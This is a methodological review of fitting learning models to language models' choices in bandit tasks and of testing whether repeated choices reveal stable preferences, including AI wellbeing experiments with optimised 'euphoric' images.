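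| | α⁺ | α⁻ | β | Before any loss | After 1 loss | After 2 | After 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.421 | 0.026 | 3.34 | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 0.250 | 0.260 | 7.42 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.47 | 0.12 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.202 | 0.117 | 5.88 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.80 |
| People | 0.935 | 0.755 | 1.33 | 0.74 | 0.32 | 0.23 | 0.22 |

After one loss, the DeepSeek and Gemini estimates give almost the same probability of choosing E, for different reasons. DeepSeek's estimate of E barely changes. Gemini's falls from 0.8 to 0.33, but its high β still turns that small advantage into a 92% probability. The difference becomes obvious after a second loss. The best reason to fit a model is that two choosers who behave similarly after one loss may behave quite differently after several.

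Wang and colleagues caution against treating these numbers as literal psychological constants and recommend comparing them only between choosers fitted with the same simple learning model. That model cannot infer that a hidden state has changed, so a sudden change of mind can appear as a high learning rate. A habit of repeating the last answer can also affect the estimated inverse temperature, as it may have done in the fixed-payoff study.

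The estimates depend heavily on the assumptions of the fitted model. Wang and colleagues' second model also updates the arm that was not chosen, as if it had produced the opposite outcome, and a parameter κ sets the size of this extra update. When they fitted this model to the same choices, DeepSeek's β on the random schedule fell from 7.5 to 2.5 and its learning rate for gains rose from 0.14 to 0.52. On the fixed schedule, κ was 0.85 for Gemini and 0.88 for GPT-5.2, compared with 0.40 for people. Wang and colleagues suggest that a high κ makes a language model rigid by lowering the value of the alternative.

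This explanation depends on a parameter, κ, that is difficult to estimate. Schaaf and colleagues simulated choices on the same task using known parameters, then tried to recover those parameters from the choices. The correlation between the true and recovered κ was below 0.1 with every fitting method. In their human data, the learning rate for gains also had almost no consistency between the two sessions when estimated with the method closest to that of Wang and colleagues. Win-stay and lose-shift were more stable, with correlations of 0.63 and 0.55.

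### Other tasks and other instructions

The study by Wang and colleagues is good evidence that DeepSeek-V3.2 responded very weakly to losses with this prompt, and that Gemini-3-Flash and GPT-5.2 were slower than people to leave an arm after a reversal. Results change with the model, the feedback and the instructions, so the study isn't evidence that language models in general are rigid.

Some models rely too much on recent outcomes. In *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns* (2025), models' choices matched those of a simple recency-based strategy in 78% to 91% of decisions on average, a much stronger recency bias than people showed. Runs of the same model can also differ. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) tested Centaur, a version of Llama further trained on people's choices in experiments, on a task in which the payoffs reversed once. Across 32 runs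 with different random seeds, the model's choices shifted only weakly on average, and in some runs they did not reverse.

Clearer feedback makes it possible to test whether choices change faster than gradual learning would allow. In *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models*, Zeng and Wang (2026) had people and models answer "left" or "right" to four nonsense words. They rewarded every correct answer and no wrong ones, and from time to time all four correct answers reversed together. A person or model that understood this could change all four answers after a single error.

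Models changed their choice after a reversal in some sessions. In these sessions, their accuracy fell to nearly zero on the first trial after the reversal and rose to about 80% on the next, compared with over 90% for people. But Zeng and Wang selected these sessions because accuracy on that next trial was above chance, so the selection accounts for part of the jump. The share of sessions that met this criterion is more informative. It was lower for models than for people, and among open models it rose with size.

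Ye (2026), in *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents*, studied this problem in agents that use software tools. Three groups of tools could do the same job, but only one group was reliable at a time, and the reliable group changed at preset points during a 90-turn session. Some sessions split into branches with the same history, and in one branch the reliable group stayed the same. This branch served as a control because a model may switch tools for reasons unrelated to failure. DeepSeek-V4-Pro made 86% of its calls to the reliable group when nothing changed, compared with 53% when the reliable group changed back to an earlier one and 40% when it changed to a new one.

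GPT-5.5 scored low for a different reason. It often called several groups in the same turn, which sent many of its calls to unreliable tools, even though it completed 87% of turns after a change to a new group. Ye's accuracy measure multiplies the shares of calls to the reliable group after each change, so it penalises this hedging heavily.

Ye then added an instruction to reuse the last successful tool and to switch groups after a failure. GPT-5.5's accuracy rose from 0.14 to 0.86 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro's from 0.38 to 0.74, but two less capable models barely improved. GPT-5.5, at least, was able to change course, and its original score reflected how it approached the task without guidance. But because the instruction supplied the strategy the test was meant to detect, the higher score shows only that the model can follow the rule, and leaves open whether it would discover the rule from the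 outcomes.

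## Fitting learning models to the choices

Win-stay and lose-shift rates describe how a language model reacts to its latest outcome. They miss influences that build up over several trials, such as the gradual fall in an arm's estimated value during a series of losses. Fitting a learning model uses the whole sequence of choices and outcomes. The researcher proposes a choice rule, calculates how probable the recorded choices are under it, and searches for the rule and settings that make them most probable.

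### From choices to a likelihood

Wilson and Collins (2019), in *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data*, suggest five candidate rules for a two-armed bandit. One is to choose at random, perhaps with a bias towards one arm. Another is to stay after a win and switch after a loss, with some noise. The others are the basic learning rule from the first section, a rule that only repeats recent choices, and a combination of these two. Wilson and Collins advise giving rivals of the favoured rule a fair chance and warn that fitting is rarely informative when simpler measures show no effect.

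Suppose a language model wins twice on K, loses on K, loses on M and then returns to K. The table shows the probability that each of three rules gives to each choice, based on the choices and payoffs before it. The learning rule has α = 0.3 and β = 5, and its values for K and M both start at 0.

| Trial | Choice and outcome | Coin toss | Repeats 75% of the time | Learning rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
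| 1 | K, win | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | K, win | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.82 |
| 3 | K, loss | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| 4 | M, loss | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.14 |
| 5 | K | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.86 |
| Product | | 0.031 | 0.018 | 0.047 |

The product of each column is the likelihood of the choices under that rule. A program then varies α and β to find the highest likelihood. Here the best values are α = 1 and the highest β the search allows, which raise the likelihood to 0.125. A chooser with these values always repeats its choice after a win and picks either option with equal probability after a loss. Five choices are too few to rule out this behavior, and short runs often give such extreme estimates.

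A rule with more parameters can fit better just by capturing noise, so a fair comparison has to penalise them. One common measure is the Bayesian information criterion:

BIC = k × ln N − 2 × ln L,

where k is the number of fitted parameters, N the number of choices and L the highest likelihood. The lowest BIC wins. For the five choices, the learning rule scores 7.4 and the coin toss 6.9, so the coin toss wins even though its likelihood is only a quarter as high. Cross-validation is an alternative, in which the researcher fits the rule to some runs and tests how well it predicts the others.

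With many runs, the researcher can estimate α and β separately for each run or once for all the runs pooled. Separate estimates are noisy, while a pooled estimate may describe none of the runs if they differ. A hierarchical fit is a compromise that gives each run its own parameters but assumes they come from a common distribution, whose mean and spread it estimates. The spread measures consistency because it indicates how much the runs differ beyond what luck in the payoffs and choices would produce. These fits can take a long time. *Fitting Reinforcement Learning Model to Behavioral Data under Bandits* (2025) describes current methods as either very slow or difficult to implement and debug, and Zhang and colleagues needed about 70 hours on a laptop to fit one of their tasks.

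The last step is to let the fitted rule play the task from an empty history and compare its choices with those of the person or language model. This is a harder test than predicting the next choice, because each prediction uses the real choices made so far. In *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, a rule that only repeats choices predicted behaviour on a reversal task reasonably well. When the rule played the task on its own, it took one arm at the start and kept choosing it with a fixed probability, so it could not respond to the reversal.

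### Extending the basic rule

Researchers extend the basic rule by changing how it learns values or how it uses them to choose. One extension, already used in the reversal study, has separate learning rates for good and bad news:

The estimate Q(a) becomes Q(a) + α⁺ × (r − Q(a)) if the reward r is above it, and Q(a) + α⁻ × (r − Q(a)) if the reward is below it.

To allow for repetition, Wilson and Collins give each arm a second number, C(a), that tracks how often the chooser has recently taken it:

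C(a) moves to C(a) + α_c × (chosen(a) − C(a)),

where chosen(a) is 1 for the arm just taken and 0 for the others. The probability of choosing an arm is then proportional to exp(β × Q(a) + β_c × C(a)). If α_c is 1, only the last choice matters. If it is lower, a habit builds up over several choices.

Zhang and colleagues use a simpler repetition term and add a bonus for uncertainty. In their rule, the probability of choosing an arm is proportional to

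exp(β × [Q(a) + φ × S(a) + ρ × last(a)]).

S(a) is the uncertainty about arm a's average payoff, expressed as a standard deviation, and last(a) is 1 for the arm chosen on the previous trial and 0 for the others. A positive φ favours more uncertain arms, which is directed exploration. A low β indicates random exploration, and a positive ρ indicates a tendency to repeat the previous choice.

### People and language models on the same tasks

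Zhang and colleagues fitted this rule to people and to six language models, all since superseded. In their first task, 45 people each played 20 games of ten rounds. Every game had two new slot machines, with average payoffs drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 10. GPT-4o-mini, Gemini-2.0-flash and DeepSeek-V3 either answered directly or wrote out their reasoning first. The researchers varied the built-in reasoning of o3-mini and Gemini-2.5-flash, but couldn't adjust that of DeepSeek-R1. Each model played 300 games in each condition.

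In this version of the rule, the learning rate falls as evidence accumulates. The first payoff from a machine moves the estimate 91% of the way to that payoff, and the second moves it 48% of the way. Uncertainty about the machine falls from 10 to 3.0 after one try and to 2.2 after two.

To see what the fitted numbers mean, suppose a player has tried one machine once. The "break-even" column, calculated from the published averages, gives the payoff from that try at which the rule is equally likely to stay or switch to the other machine. Below that payoff, the rule is more likely to switch.

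| Player | β | φ | ρ | Break-even payoff | Regret per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.44 | 1.08 | 1.08 | 7 | 11.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.21 | −0.26 | 0.59 | −3 | 13.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini, thinking out loud | 0.29 | 0.11 | −0.10 | 1 | 12.7 |
| Gemini-2.0-flash | 0.26 | −0.11 | 1.10 | −2 | 11.0 |
| Gemini-2.0-flash, thinking out loud | 0.30 | 1.67 | 1.94 | 11 | 15.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.27 | −0.22 | 0.52 | −2 | 10.9 |
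| DeepSeek-V3, thinking out loud | 0.32 | 2.55 | 2.02 | 17 | 16.6 |
| o3-mini, low reasoning | 0.38 | 1.20 | 3.91 | 5 | 11.9 |
| o3-mini, high reasoning | 0.42 | 2.56 | 4.64 | 15 | 14.1 |
| Gemini-2.5-flash, reasoning off | 0.15 | 0.36 | 2.41 | 0 | 19.7 |
| Gemini-2.5-flash, reasoning on | 0.45 | 1.10 | 0.24 | 8 | 15.7 |

More thinking raised both β and φ in all five comparisons, which means less random and more directed exploration. DeepSeek-V3 changed the most. Without thinking, it tended to stay with the first machine unless the payoff was below about −2. When it thought out loud, it tended to try the other machine unless the payoff was above 17, a level reached in only about 5% of games. Changing the sampling temperature had no systematic effect on the estimates.

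Exploring more didn't usually reduce regret, which rose in three of the five comparisons. The games are probably too short for exploration to reduce it reliably. Trying each machine once loses 11.3 points on average, because one of the two tries is on the worse machine. Only eight rounds then remain to use what was learned.

The estimates also varied more among people than among runs of the same language model. The spread in φ was 0.85 among people and between 0.05 and 0.50 in the language-model conditions.

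In cross-validation, adding φ and ρ raised the typical probability that the fitted model gave to the actual choice from 0.70 to 0.82 for DeepSeek-R1, but only from 0.680 to 0.683 for GPT-4o-mini without thinking. A different rule, in which choices become less random as total uncertainty falls, did better still for DeepSeek-R1 (0.85) and slightly better for people. Zhang and colleagues used the same rule for every player so they could compare the parameters, but it wasn't always the best description of the choices.

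### When an uncertainty bonus misleads

The second task had four machines and lasted 300 rounds. Their average payoffs started at 20, 40, 60 and 80, then drifted at random while tending back towards 50. The human data came from 31 men in the placebo condition of a drug study. Each language-model condition had 15 runs. The table shows some of the results, along with those of the UCB algorithm.

| Player | φ | β × φ | Regret |
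|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.88 | 0.15 | 1,509 |
| GPT-4o-mini | −7.98 | −0.75 | 3,599 |
| GPT-4o-mini, thinking out loud | −10.46 | −0.46 | 2,473 |
| Gemini-2.0-flash | −6.06 | −0.50 | 3,686 |
| Gemini-2.0-flash, thinking out loud | −2.76 | −0.26 | 1,504 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | −4.42 | −0.61 | 3,089 |
| DeepSeek-V3, thinking out loud | −3.46 | −0.32 | 1,678 |
| UCB | −9.98 | −0.57 | 2,308 |

Every language-model condition had a negative φ. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the models failed to use effective directed exploration when payoffs drifted. But UCB, which explores uncertain arms by design, also had a strongly negative φ, so one can't infer from a negative φ that a chooser lacks directed exploration.

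The likely reason is that the fitted rule assumes the player knows how payoffs drift, so its uncertainty about a machine grows while the player leaves that machine alone. UCB treats payoffs as fixed, so it goes back to neglected machines less often than the rule predicts, and in the fit this looks like avoiding uncertainty. The same could be true of the language models, because they were told about "uncertain rewards over time" but not that the averages would change.

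Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the rule may be wrong for language models and algorithms, but argue that its parameters still capture meaningful features of behaviour. They say that UCB gets a positive φ, which is true in the two-armed task but not in the drifting one. Their test of epsilon-greedy in the two-armed task also casts doubt on the argument, because this algorithm ignores uncertainty, yet its φ rose to 27 when it chose at random 90% of the time.

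Part of the problem is that φ affects choices only after it is multiplied by β. For that epsilon-greedy player, β was 0.012, so a unit of uncertainty changed the log-odds by only 0.32. The product β × φ is therefore better for comparing players. By this measure, uncertainty had a weaker effect on GPT-4o-mini's choices when it thought out loud, although judging by φ alone, it avoided uncertain machines more strongly. The product moved closer to zero with more thinking in all five comparisons.

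The regret figures, which don't depend on the fitted rule, give stronger evidence that thinking helped. Regret fell in all five comparisons, and Gemini-2.0-flash did about as well as people when it thought out loud.

### Values that depend on the original pair

*Large Language Models are Biased Reinforcement Learners* (Hayes, Yax and Palminteri, 2024) tested what happens when arms appear in new combinations. The study ran GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mixtral on five tasks with two prompts, repeating each combination 30 times for a total of 1,200 runs. These models are old, so the size of the effects may not apply to current ones.

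In one task, the model learned about eight slot machines in four fixed pairs. Their average payoffs were $15 and $18, $21 and $24, $27 and $30, and $33 and $36. After each choice, the prompt showed the payoffs of both machines, so the model didn't need to explore. After 60 training trials, the model chose once between the machines in each of the 28 possible pairs, without seeing any more payoffs.

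To choose well in the original pairs, the model only has to learn which machine in each pair usually pays more. That isn't enough for the new pairs. The $18 machine was the better one in its original pair and the $33 machine was the worse one in its own, but the $33 machine is the better choice when the two are paired.

There are 16 ways to pair a machine that was better in its original pair with one that was worse. In ten of them the formerly better machine also pays more, so an ideal player would choose it 62.5% of the time. The language models chose it 72.1% of the time when the prompt listed the payoffs neutrally, and 92.6% of the time when the prompt also compared the two payoffs after each trial. Even if they always chose the higher-paying machine in those ten pairs, a rate of 92.6% means they chose the lower-paying machine about 80% of the time in the other six. Hayes and colleagues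 call this a relative value bias.

Across all five tasks, the added comparisons raised accuracy in training from 74.6% to 81.5% but lowered accuracy in the later test from 77.1% to 73.4%. The bias was statistically significant in four tasks with the comparisons and in two without them. The task that showed no bias with either prompt could have shown only a small one, because an ideal player would already choose the formerly better machine 96.9% of the time.

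To describe the bias, Hayes and colleagues changed how the learning rule codes a reward:

v = (1 − ω) × absolute value + ω × relative value.

The absolute value is the reward's position, from 0 to 1, within the range of all rewards seen so far. The relative value is its position within the range of rewards on that trial, so in a pair the better reward counts as 1 and the worse as 0. The average ω was 0.13 with the neutral prompt and 0.26 with the comparisons.

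Suppose ω is 0.26 and payoffs always equal their averages, which range from $15 to $36. The $18 machine has an absolute value of 0.14 and a relative value of 1, which gives it a coded value of 0.37. The $21 machine, which was worse in its pair, gets only 0.21, so it ranks below the $18 machine despite paying more. The $33 machine was also worse in its pair, but its coded value of 0.63 still puts it above the $18 machine. An ω of this size therefore reverses choices between machines with similar payoffs, but not between machines whose payoffs are far apart.

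A language model can choose almost perfectly in every pair it has practised and still make choices that contradict the payoffs when the same arms appear in new pairs, so a consistency test that only repeats the original pairs would not reveal the problem. Hayes and colleagues mention an earlier experiment in which asking models to estimate the expected payoffs before choosing almost eliminated the bias, so reasoning may reduce it.

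### Learning more from good outcomes

Several studies report that language models learn more from wins than from losses. Schubert, Jagadish and colleagues (2024), in *In-Context Learning Agents Are Asymmetric Belief Updaters*, had Claude 1.2 play pairs of slot machines in four imaginary casinos, with 24 visits to each casino. Over 50 runs, the average learning rate was 0.86 for better-than-expected outcomes and 0.08 for worse-than-expected ones. Seven other models showed an asymmetry in the same direction.

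Two variations changed the pattern. When the prompt also showed what the unchosen machine would have paid, the model learned more from that machine's bad outcomes than from its good ones. Schubert and colleagues interpret this as confirmation bias, since the model gave more weight to outcomes that supported its own choice. When the record described choices made by "someone else", a single learning rate for both kinds of outcome fitted those trials better. Schubert and colleagues also trained small networks from scratch to earn rewards on similar tasks. These networks developed the same asymmetries, which suggests that asymmetric learning may be a good strategy for them.

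A habit of repeating choices could produce much the same fitted learning rates. The fitted rule tends to stay with an arm if good outcomes raise that arm's value and bad ones hardly lower it, or if bad news about the other arm gets more weight. Schubert and colleagues didn't include a repetition term, so any such habit would show up in their learning rates. They acknowledge that some other process might explain the pattern.

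Sugawara and Katahira (2021), in *Dissociation between asymmetric value updating and perseverance in human reinforcement learning*, demonstrated the problem with simulated choosers. When the choosers had equal learning rates and a habit of repeating choices, fitting a model without a repetition term produced a false difference between the learning rates. When they had unequal learning rates and no such habit, fitting a model with equal learning rates produced a false habit. A model that allowed both unequal learning rates and repetition distinguished the two cases.

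They then fitted the combined rule to choices by people, with 143 participants in each version of the experiment. The apparent asymmetry disappeared when the repetition term covered several earlier choices, but not when it covered only the last one. The asymmetry held up in only one of two older data sets. The result for language models therefore needs to be checked with a fit whose repetition term covers several earlier choices, especially since some models copy frequent answers from their record.

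Unequal learning rates can also be mistaken for relative values. Hayes and colleagues found that a rule with two learning rates and no relative values reproduced part of the bias in their transfer test. The version with relative values fitted better, but neither version had a repetition term.

### When different parameters fit equally well

Learning rate (α) and inverse temperature (β) can compensate for each other. If arm A wins on its first try and B is untried, the log-odds of choosing A again are α × β. Any two settings with the same product predict the same choice, and only later outcomes can distinguish them. The table gives the probability of choosing A again while B remains untried.

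| Outcomes of A so far | α = 0.1, β = 10 | α = 0.5, β = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Win | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Win, win, win | 0.94 | 0.85 |
| Win, loss | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| Win, loss, loss, loss | 0.67 | 0.53 |

Distinguishing 0.71 from 0.62 with reasonable confidence would take about 100 choices made after exactly one win and one loss. A fit combines evidence from many different histories, so it needs fewer choices after any one of them. But if the payoffs rarely produce a series of losses, even a long run may not be enough to tell the two settings apart.

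A very high β is also difficult to estimate. Suppose A's estimated value is 0.2 above B's for 100 trials. A chooser with β = 30 has a 78% chance of never taking B, and one with β = 60 will almost certainly never take it. Most runs would therefore look the same under either value. This is one way estimates can end up at the upper limit, as they did in the equal-payoff study by Wang and colleagues.

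The standard check for such problems is parameter recovery, which Schaaf and colleagues used on the reversal task. It tests whether fitting a model to simulated choices recovers the parameters used to generate them. The simulation should have the same payoffs and number of trials as the real experiment. *A tutorial on fitting joint models of M/EEG and behavior* warns that a fit can produce realistic-looking estimates and still fail this test, and that some of a rule's parameters may be recoverable while others aren't.

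A related check, model recovery, tests whether the comparison picks the rule that generated the choices. *Competing value signals impair reward-learning via dopaminergic mechanisms and increase exploration*, a study of people, used 200 simulations for this check, with parameters drawn from the range observed in its participants.

Zhang and colleagues tested parameter recovery for the drifting task with 100 simulated players and 300 rounds each. The true average φ was 0.88 and the estimate was 0.87, and the other estimated averages were also close to their true values. This supports their estimates for people, because they based the simulated players on the human results. It gives weaker support for the estimates for language models, which had only 15 runs per condition and a negative φ. The test also doesn't show whether games of ten rounds are long enough to recover the parameters.

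### What a good fit leaves open

Parameter recovery tests whether fitting recovers the correct parameters when choices follow the assumed learning rule, but it can't show that a language model follows that rule. A language model can reread the whole history before every choice, so it doesn't have to update a stored value after each trial. It might average the payoffs, count recent wins or copy a common answer, and still produce choices that the learning rule fits well.

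An experimenter can test the rule directly by finding histories that it treats as the same. If the starting values are 0, a single win on K gives K a value of α. So does a loss on K followed by a win, because the loss leaves the value at 0. The basic rule therefore predicts the same next choice after both histories, whatever α and β are. A language model that averages payoffs would be less likely to choose K after the second history, since K's average would be 0.5 instead of 1. The experimenter can put each history in many fresh prompts and compare the choices.

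Hayes and colleagues also looked inside the network. They ran their $15-to-$36 task on Gemma-7B, an open model with no chat training, and recorded activity in its last hidden layer. With the neutral prompt, 3% of the layer's 3,072 units tracked the difference in relative value between the two machines and 19% tracked the difference in absolute value. With the added comparisons, 72% tracked the relative difference and 2% the absolute difference. The network therefore contained information about relative value, but this correlation doesn't show that the network used it to choose.

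Schubert and colleagues suggest intervening on the model's units instead. If some units track worse-than-expected outcomes, disabling them should make the model's learning more optimistic. If disabling them didn't change the choices, the fitted learning rates would still summarise the model's behaviour, but those units would not be producing it.

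## Inferring preferences from repeated choices

In the experiments so far, the arms gave points, coins or tokens. An arm can instead lead to content without a score, such as a topic, a task or an image. If a language model comes to choose the arm that leads to X, and switches to another arm when the experimenter moves X there, then X itself is affecting the model's choices. Calling this a preference also requires evidence that the choices stay stable when the experimenter changes things unrelated to X.

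### Arms that lead to content

Suppose door K leads to a request for a short poem and door M leads to a list of invoices to sort. The prompt names the doors but not the tasks, so the model's choice on trial 1 can reflect only the labels and their order. The program then shows the task behind the chosen door, the model does it, and the program adds both to the record. After 50 trials, the program swaps the two tasks without telling the model.

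The table shows how often four simple choosers would pick K late in each half of the run.

| Chooser | K leads to poems (trials 26–50) | K leads to invoices (trials 76–100) |
|---|---|---|
| Goes where the poems are | Mostly K | Mostly M |
| Favours the label K | Mostly K | Mostly K |
| Repeats its first choice | K in some runs, M in others | Same door as before |
| Alternates for variety | Half and half | Half and half |

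Only the first chooser follows the poems. The last chooser has the same share as a coin toss, but it switches on every trial rather than on about half of them. Half of the runs should start with the poems behind M, so that a growing preference for one label isn't mistaken for a response to the swap.

A model that stays at K after the swap is harder to interpret. It may have no preference about poems, or it may react slowly to any change, as DeepSeek-V3.2 did when its coins reversed. Running the same swap with points behind the doors helps separate these explanations. If the model follows the points within a few trials but not the poems, slow adaptation doesn't explain why it stayed at K.

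Without a score, no arm is best, so regret is undefined and choosing to sort invoices on every trial isn't a mistake. The prompt also has to give the model some reason to choose. "Pick whichever you like" encourages an answer about what an assistant ought to like, while "open one door per round" doesn't state the aim.

Many preference studies don't hide tasks behind doors and instead ask the model directly, "Would you rather write a poem or sort invoices?" This takes fewer resources and doesn't require the model to learn anything, but it measures a reaction to a description. When the tasks are hidden, the model's choices have to depend on what it found behind the doors.

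### What consistency requires

The first requirement is that the model makes the same choice when asked again from an empty history, although a moderate preference won't produce perfect agreement. If a model picks the poem with probability 0.8, two independent answers agree with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. An agreement rate of 68% is therefore compatible with a stable preference, and the share of many runs in which the model picks the poem is a better measure than the number of changed answers. Spicer and colleagues (2024) found that people also don't always make the same choice when they face a risky decision again.

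If the model's choices reflect a preference between tasks, rewording the options should make little difference. A model that chooses "write a short poem" over the invoices 80% of the time should choose "compose a few lines of verse" about as often. A drop to 50% would suggest that it was responding to the wording rather than the task. Testing several rewordings is better than testing one, because a single paraphrase may change the task slightly.

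Swapping the labels should not change which content the model chooses more often. Suppose K's share of choices late in a run is 85% when K leads to the poems and 35% when it leads to the invoices. The poems' share is then 85% in one version and 65% in the other, an average of 75%, while K's average share is 60%. Relative to an even split, the content adds 25 points and the label adds 10. This is the same counterbalancing used earlier for arms with equal rewards.

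Choices among three options should also be transitive. If the model picks poems over invoices and invoices over proofreading, it should pick poems over proofreading. Picking proofreading over poems would create a cycle with no favourite. A model that chose at random within each pair would still be transitive 75% of the time, because only two of the eight possible sets of answers are cycles. A transitivity rate of 80% would therefore be weak evidence of a ranking.

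Position bias can produce perfectly transitive choices. If the experimenter always lists poems before invoices, and both before proofreading, a model that always picks the first option appears to rank the three tasks consistently. Presenting each pair in both orders exposes the bias, because the model then picks each option half the time.

An option that the model never takes should not affect its choice between the others. Suppose it picks poems 60% of the time and invoices 40%. The experimenter adds a third option, copying out a telephone directory, and the model stops choosing it once it has seen the task. If the model then picks poems 75% of the time, adding the directory has changed how it treats the other two tasks. If a chooser's values don't depend on what else is available, a new option can make it choose an old one less often, but not more often. The relative value bias described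 in the previous section is a related failure, because the value of a slot machine depended on the machine beside it.

This test can mislead when the new option is similar to an old one. If the new door leads to limericks, it may take 25 percentage points from poems and none from invoices, so the model picks poems 35% of the time, limericks 25% and invoices 40%. Invoices are now the most common choice, but the model still picks some kind of verse 60% of the time, so its choices aren't inconsistent.

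Finally, there should be a price at which the choice gives way. The experimenter adds s points to the invoices and none to the poems, and fits

P(poem) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(b − λ × s))),

where b is the pull of the poem with no points at stake and λ is the effect of one point. The choice is even when s = b / λ, which is the price. With b = 2.2 and λ = 0.22, the results would be:

| Points added to the invoices | Share choosing the poem |
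|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 5 | 75% |
| 10 | 50% |
| 20 | 10% |

Here the poem is worth about 10 points. If the model still chooses the poem 90% of the time however many points it gives up, it could have a very strong preference or be ignoring the points. Putting the same task behind both doors and varying only the points would show which.

A 2024 study, *Can LLMs make trade-offs involving stipulated pain and pleasure states?*, used a trade-off of this kind. It told models to score as many points as possible in a game. In one version, the prompt said that the highest-scoring option would also cause the model pain, and in another that a lower-scoring option would bring it pleasure. Some of the models, all now old, gave up points once the stated pain or pleasure was intense enough. But the pain existed only as a sentence in the prompt, so a model could have avoided it because it treated the sentence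 as a rule of the game.

Mikaelson and colleagues (2025) looked for such trade-offs in 48 combinations of model and scenario and found meaningful ones in only 5.

The requirements are most informative when applied together, because a trivial rule can satisfy most of them. For example, a model that always chooses the task with the shortest description will give the same answer when asked again, ignore labels, rank any three tasks transitively and keep the same choice when a longer fourth option is added. Only rewording the descriptions reveals that its choices don't depend on the content of the tasks.

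### From pairs to a scale

*AI Wellbeing* (2026), by Ren, Li and colleagues at the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, includes a bandit experiment with content arms. The study covered 56 models and aimed to measure "functional wellbeing", the degree to which a model behaves as though some experiences are good for it and others bad. Its abstract says that current systems are not necessarily conscious.

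Most of the study used direct comparisons rather than a bandit. Williams (2026), in *Do bots feel bad?*, a philosophical review of such experiments, describes the procedure. The researchers put two conversation transcripts into a model's prompt, formatted as if the model had taken part in both, and asked which experience had made it "more happy / less sad". They then gave each conversation a score with a mean μ and a standard deviation σ. In this kind of model, named after the psychologist Louis Thurstone, the probability of choosing A over B is

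P(A over B) = Φ((μ(A) − μ(B)) / √(σ(A)² + σ(B)²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. On the project's website, the Center for AI Safety gives coding a score of +0.70, formatting data +0.50, and producing low-quality text for search engines −1.17. If every σ were 1, the model would choose coding over the search-engine text 91% of the time, and over formatting data 56% of the time.

These scores assume transitivity, because means can always be ranked. A model that picked A over B, B over C and C over A, each 80% of the time, would get three equal means, so the scores would predict 50% for every pair. A good fit is therefore evidence that cycles are uncommon. According to Williams, the scores predicted the choices of a wide range of models, and larger models were more coherent.

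The scores from pairs agreed less closely with another measure, for which the researchers asked models to rate each experience from 1 to 7. Across 42 models, the average correlation between the two was 0.47, so one measure accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in the other. The correlation was higher in more capable models. Both measures also rely on written questions about happiness, and a model could answer both by judging how pleasant the conversation would seem to a reader.

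### The euphoric image bandit

Ren and colleagues next created images that a model would choose over almost anything else, and called them euphorics. *AI “Euphorics” Experiments* (2026), an explainer on the study, describes a program that starts from an image of uniform noise and changes its pixels in small steps, each time in the direction that raises the model's preference score. For Qwen 2.5 VL 72B, an open model that accepts images, the score began at about −2, passed that of the best natural image after about 75 steps and levelled off near +4.5 within 500. People see coloured static in these images, but the models described kittens, baby pandas, hearts, smiley faces and a woman holding a laughing baby.

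Running the same procedure in reverse gave dysphorics, which the models described as distorted faces, blood and insects.

In the bandit, a model chose among four options that looked alike. Each led to a different pool of images: euphoric, good natural, poor natural or dysphoric. The model had no description of the pools and saw an image only after choosing. The first 4 rounds were forced so that it saw each option at least once, and it then chose freely. Over 100 rounds, three models picked the euphoric option much more often than the 25% expected from random choice:

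| Model | Share of choices for the euphoric option |
|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 VL 32B | 61% |
| Qwen 2.5 VL 72B | 82% |
| Qwen 3 VL 32B | 78% |

The choice shares don't support the description of this result as "human-like levels of addiction" in Gioino's (2026) news report on the study, *Addiction, emotional distress, dread of dull tasks*. Any chooser that learns from outcomes goes back to the option it ranks highest, whether or not that option resembles a drug. Showing addiction would require further evidence, such as continued choice of the option despite growing penalties, and the comparison with people would require human data from a similar task.

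The shares also don't measure how strongly the images attract each model. A share of 82% could come from a model that took the euphoric option on 76% of trials and an option at random on the other 24%, or from a set of runs in which 82% settled permanently on the euphoric option and the rest settled on other options. The 61% for Qwen 2.5 VL 32B could mean a weaker attraction, more exploration or slower learning.

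The design has useful controls. Dysphoric images are made by the same procedure as euphoric ones and also look like static to people, so a general attraction to strange images should lead the model to choose both. The good natural images test whether any pleasant picture would be chosen as often. Knowing how the remaining choices were divided would help a lot in judging both possibilities, but the explainer reports only the euphoric share. It also doesn't give the prompt or the number of runs, or mention shuffling the options.

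### Other ways to get the same result

If the options were not shuffled and the euphoric option always appeared in the same position, a shared bias towards that position would raise its share of choices in all three models. The models all belong to the Qwen family, and related models may favour the same position in a list.

A model that copied its first free choice would stay on one option for the whole run, so its average share for the euphoric option would equal the rate at which that first choice was euphoric. Copying can therefore turn a euphoric first choice into a long streak, but when the options are shuffled, it can't explain why the first choice was euphoric. The order of the forced rounds also matters, because if the euphoric option always came last among them, a model that repeats its most recent choice would pick it every time.

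Salience is harder to rule out. An image optimised to an extreme may have an unusually large effect on the text that follows, and the model may return to whichever option stands out most in its prompt. The dysphoric pool partly controls for this, since its images are also extreme. A closer control would be a pool of images optimised to be memorable but neither liked nor disliked. If the model also kept returning to that pool, salience would be a good explanation.

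The images may also carry an implied instruction. The models described hearts and smiley faces in one pool and blood and visual glitches in another. A model that chooses repeatedly without a stated aim may read a smiley face as "correct" and a glitch as "wrong". It would then be playing an ordinary bandit for a score that the experimenter never intended to give. The experimenter could tell the model that the images don't reflect its performance, or could ask it to collect the images it would least like to see. If asked to do the latter, a model should choose the dysphoric option, and the number of trials on which it didn't would indicate how much the other images attract it despite the instruction.

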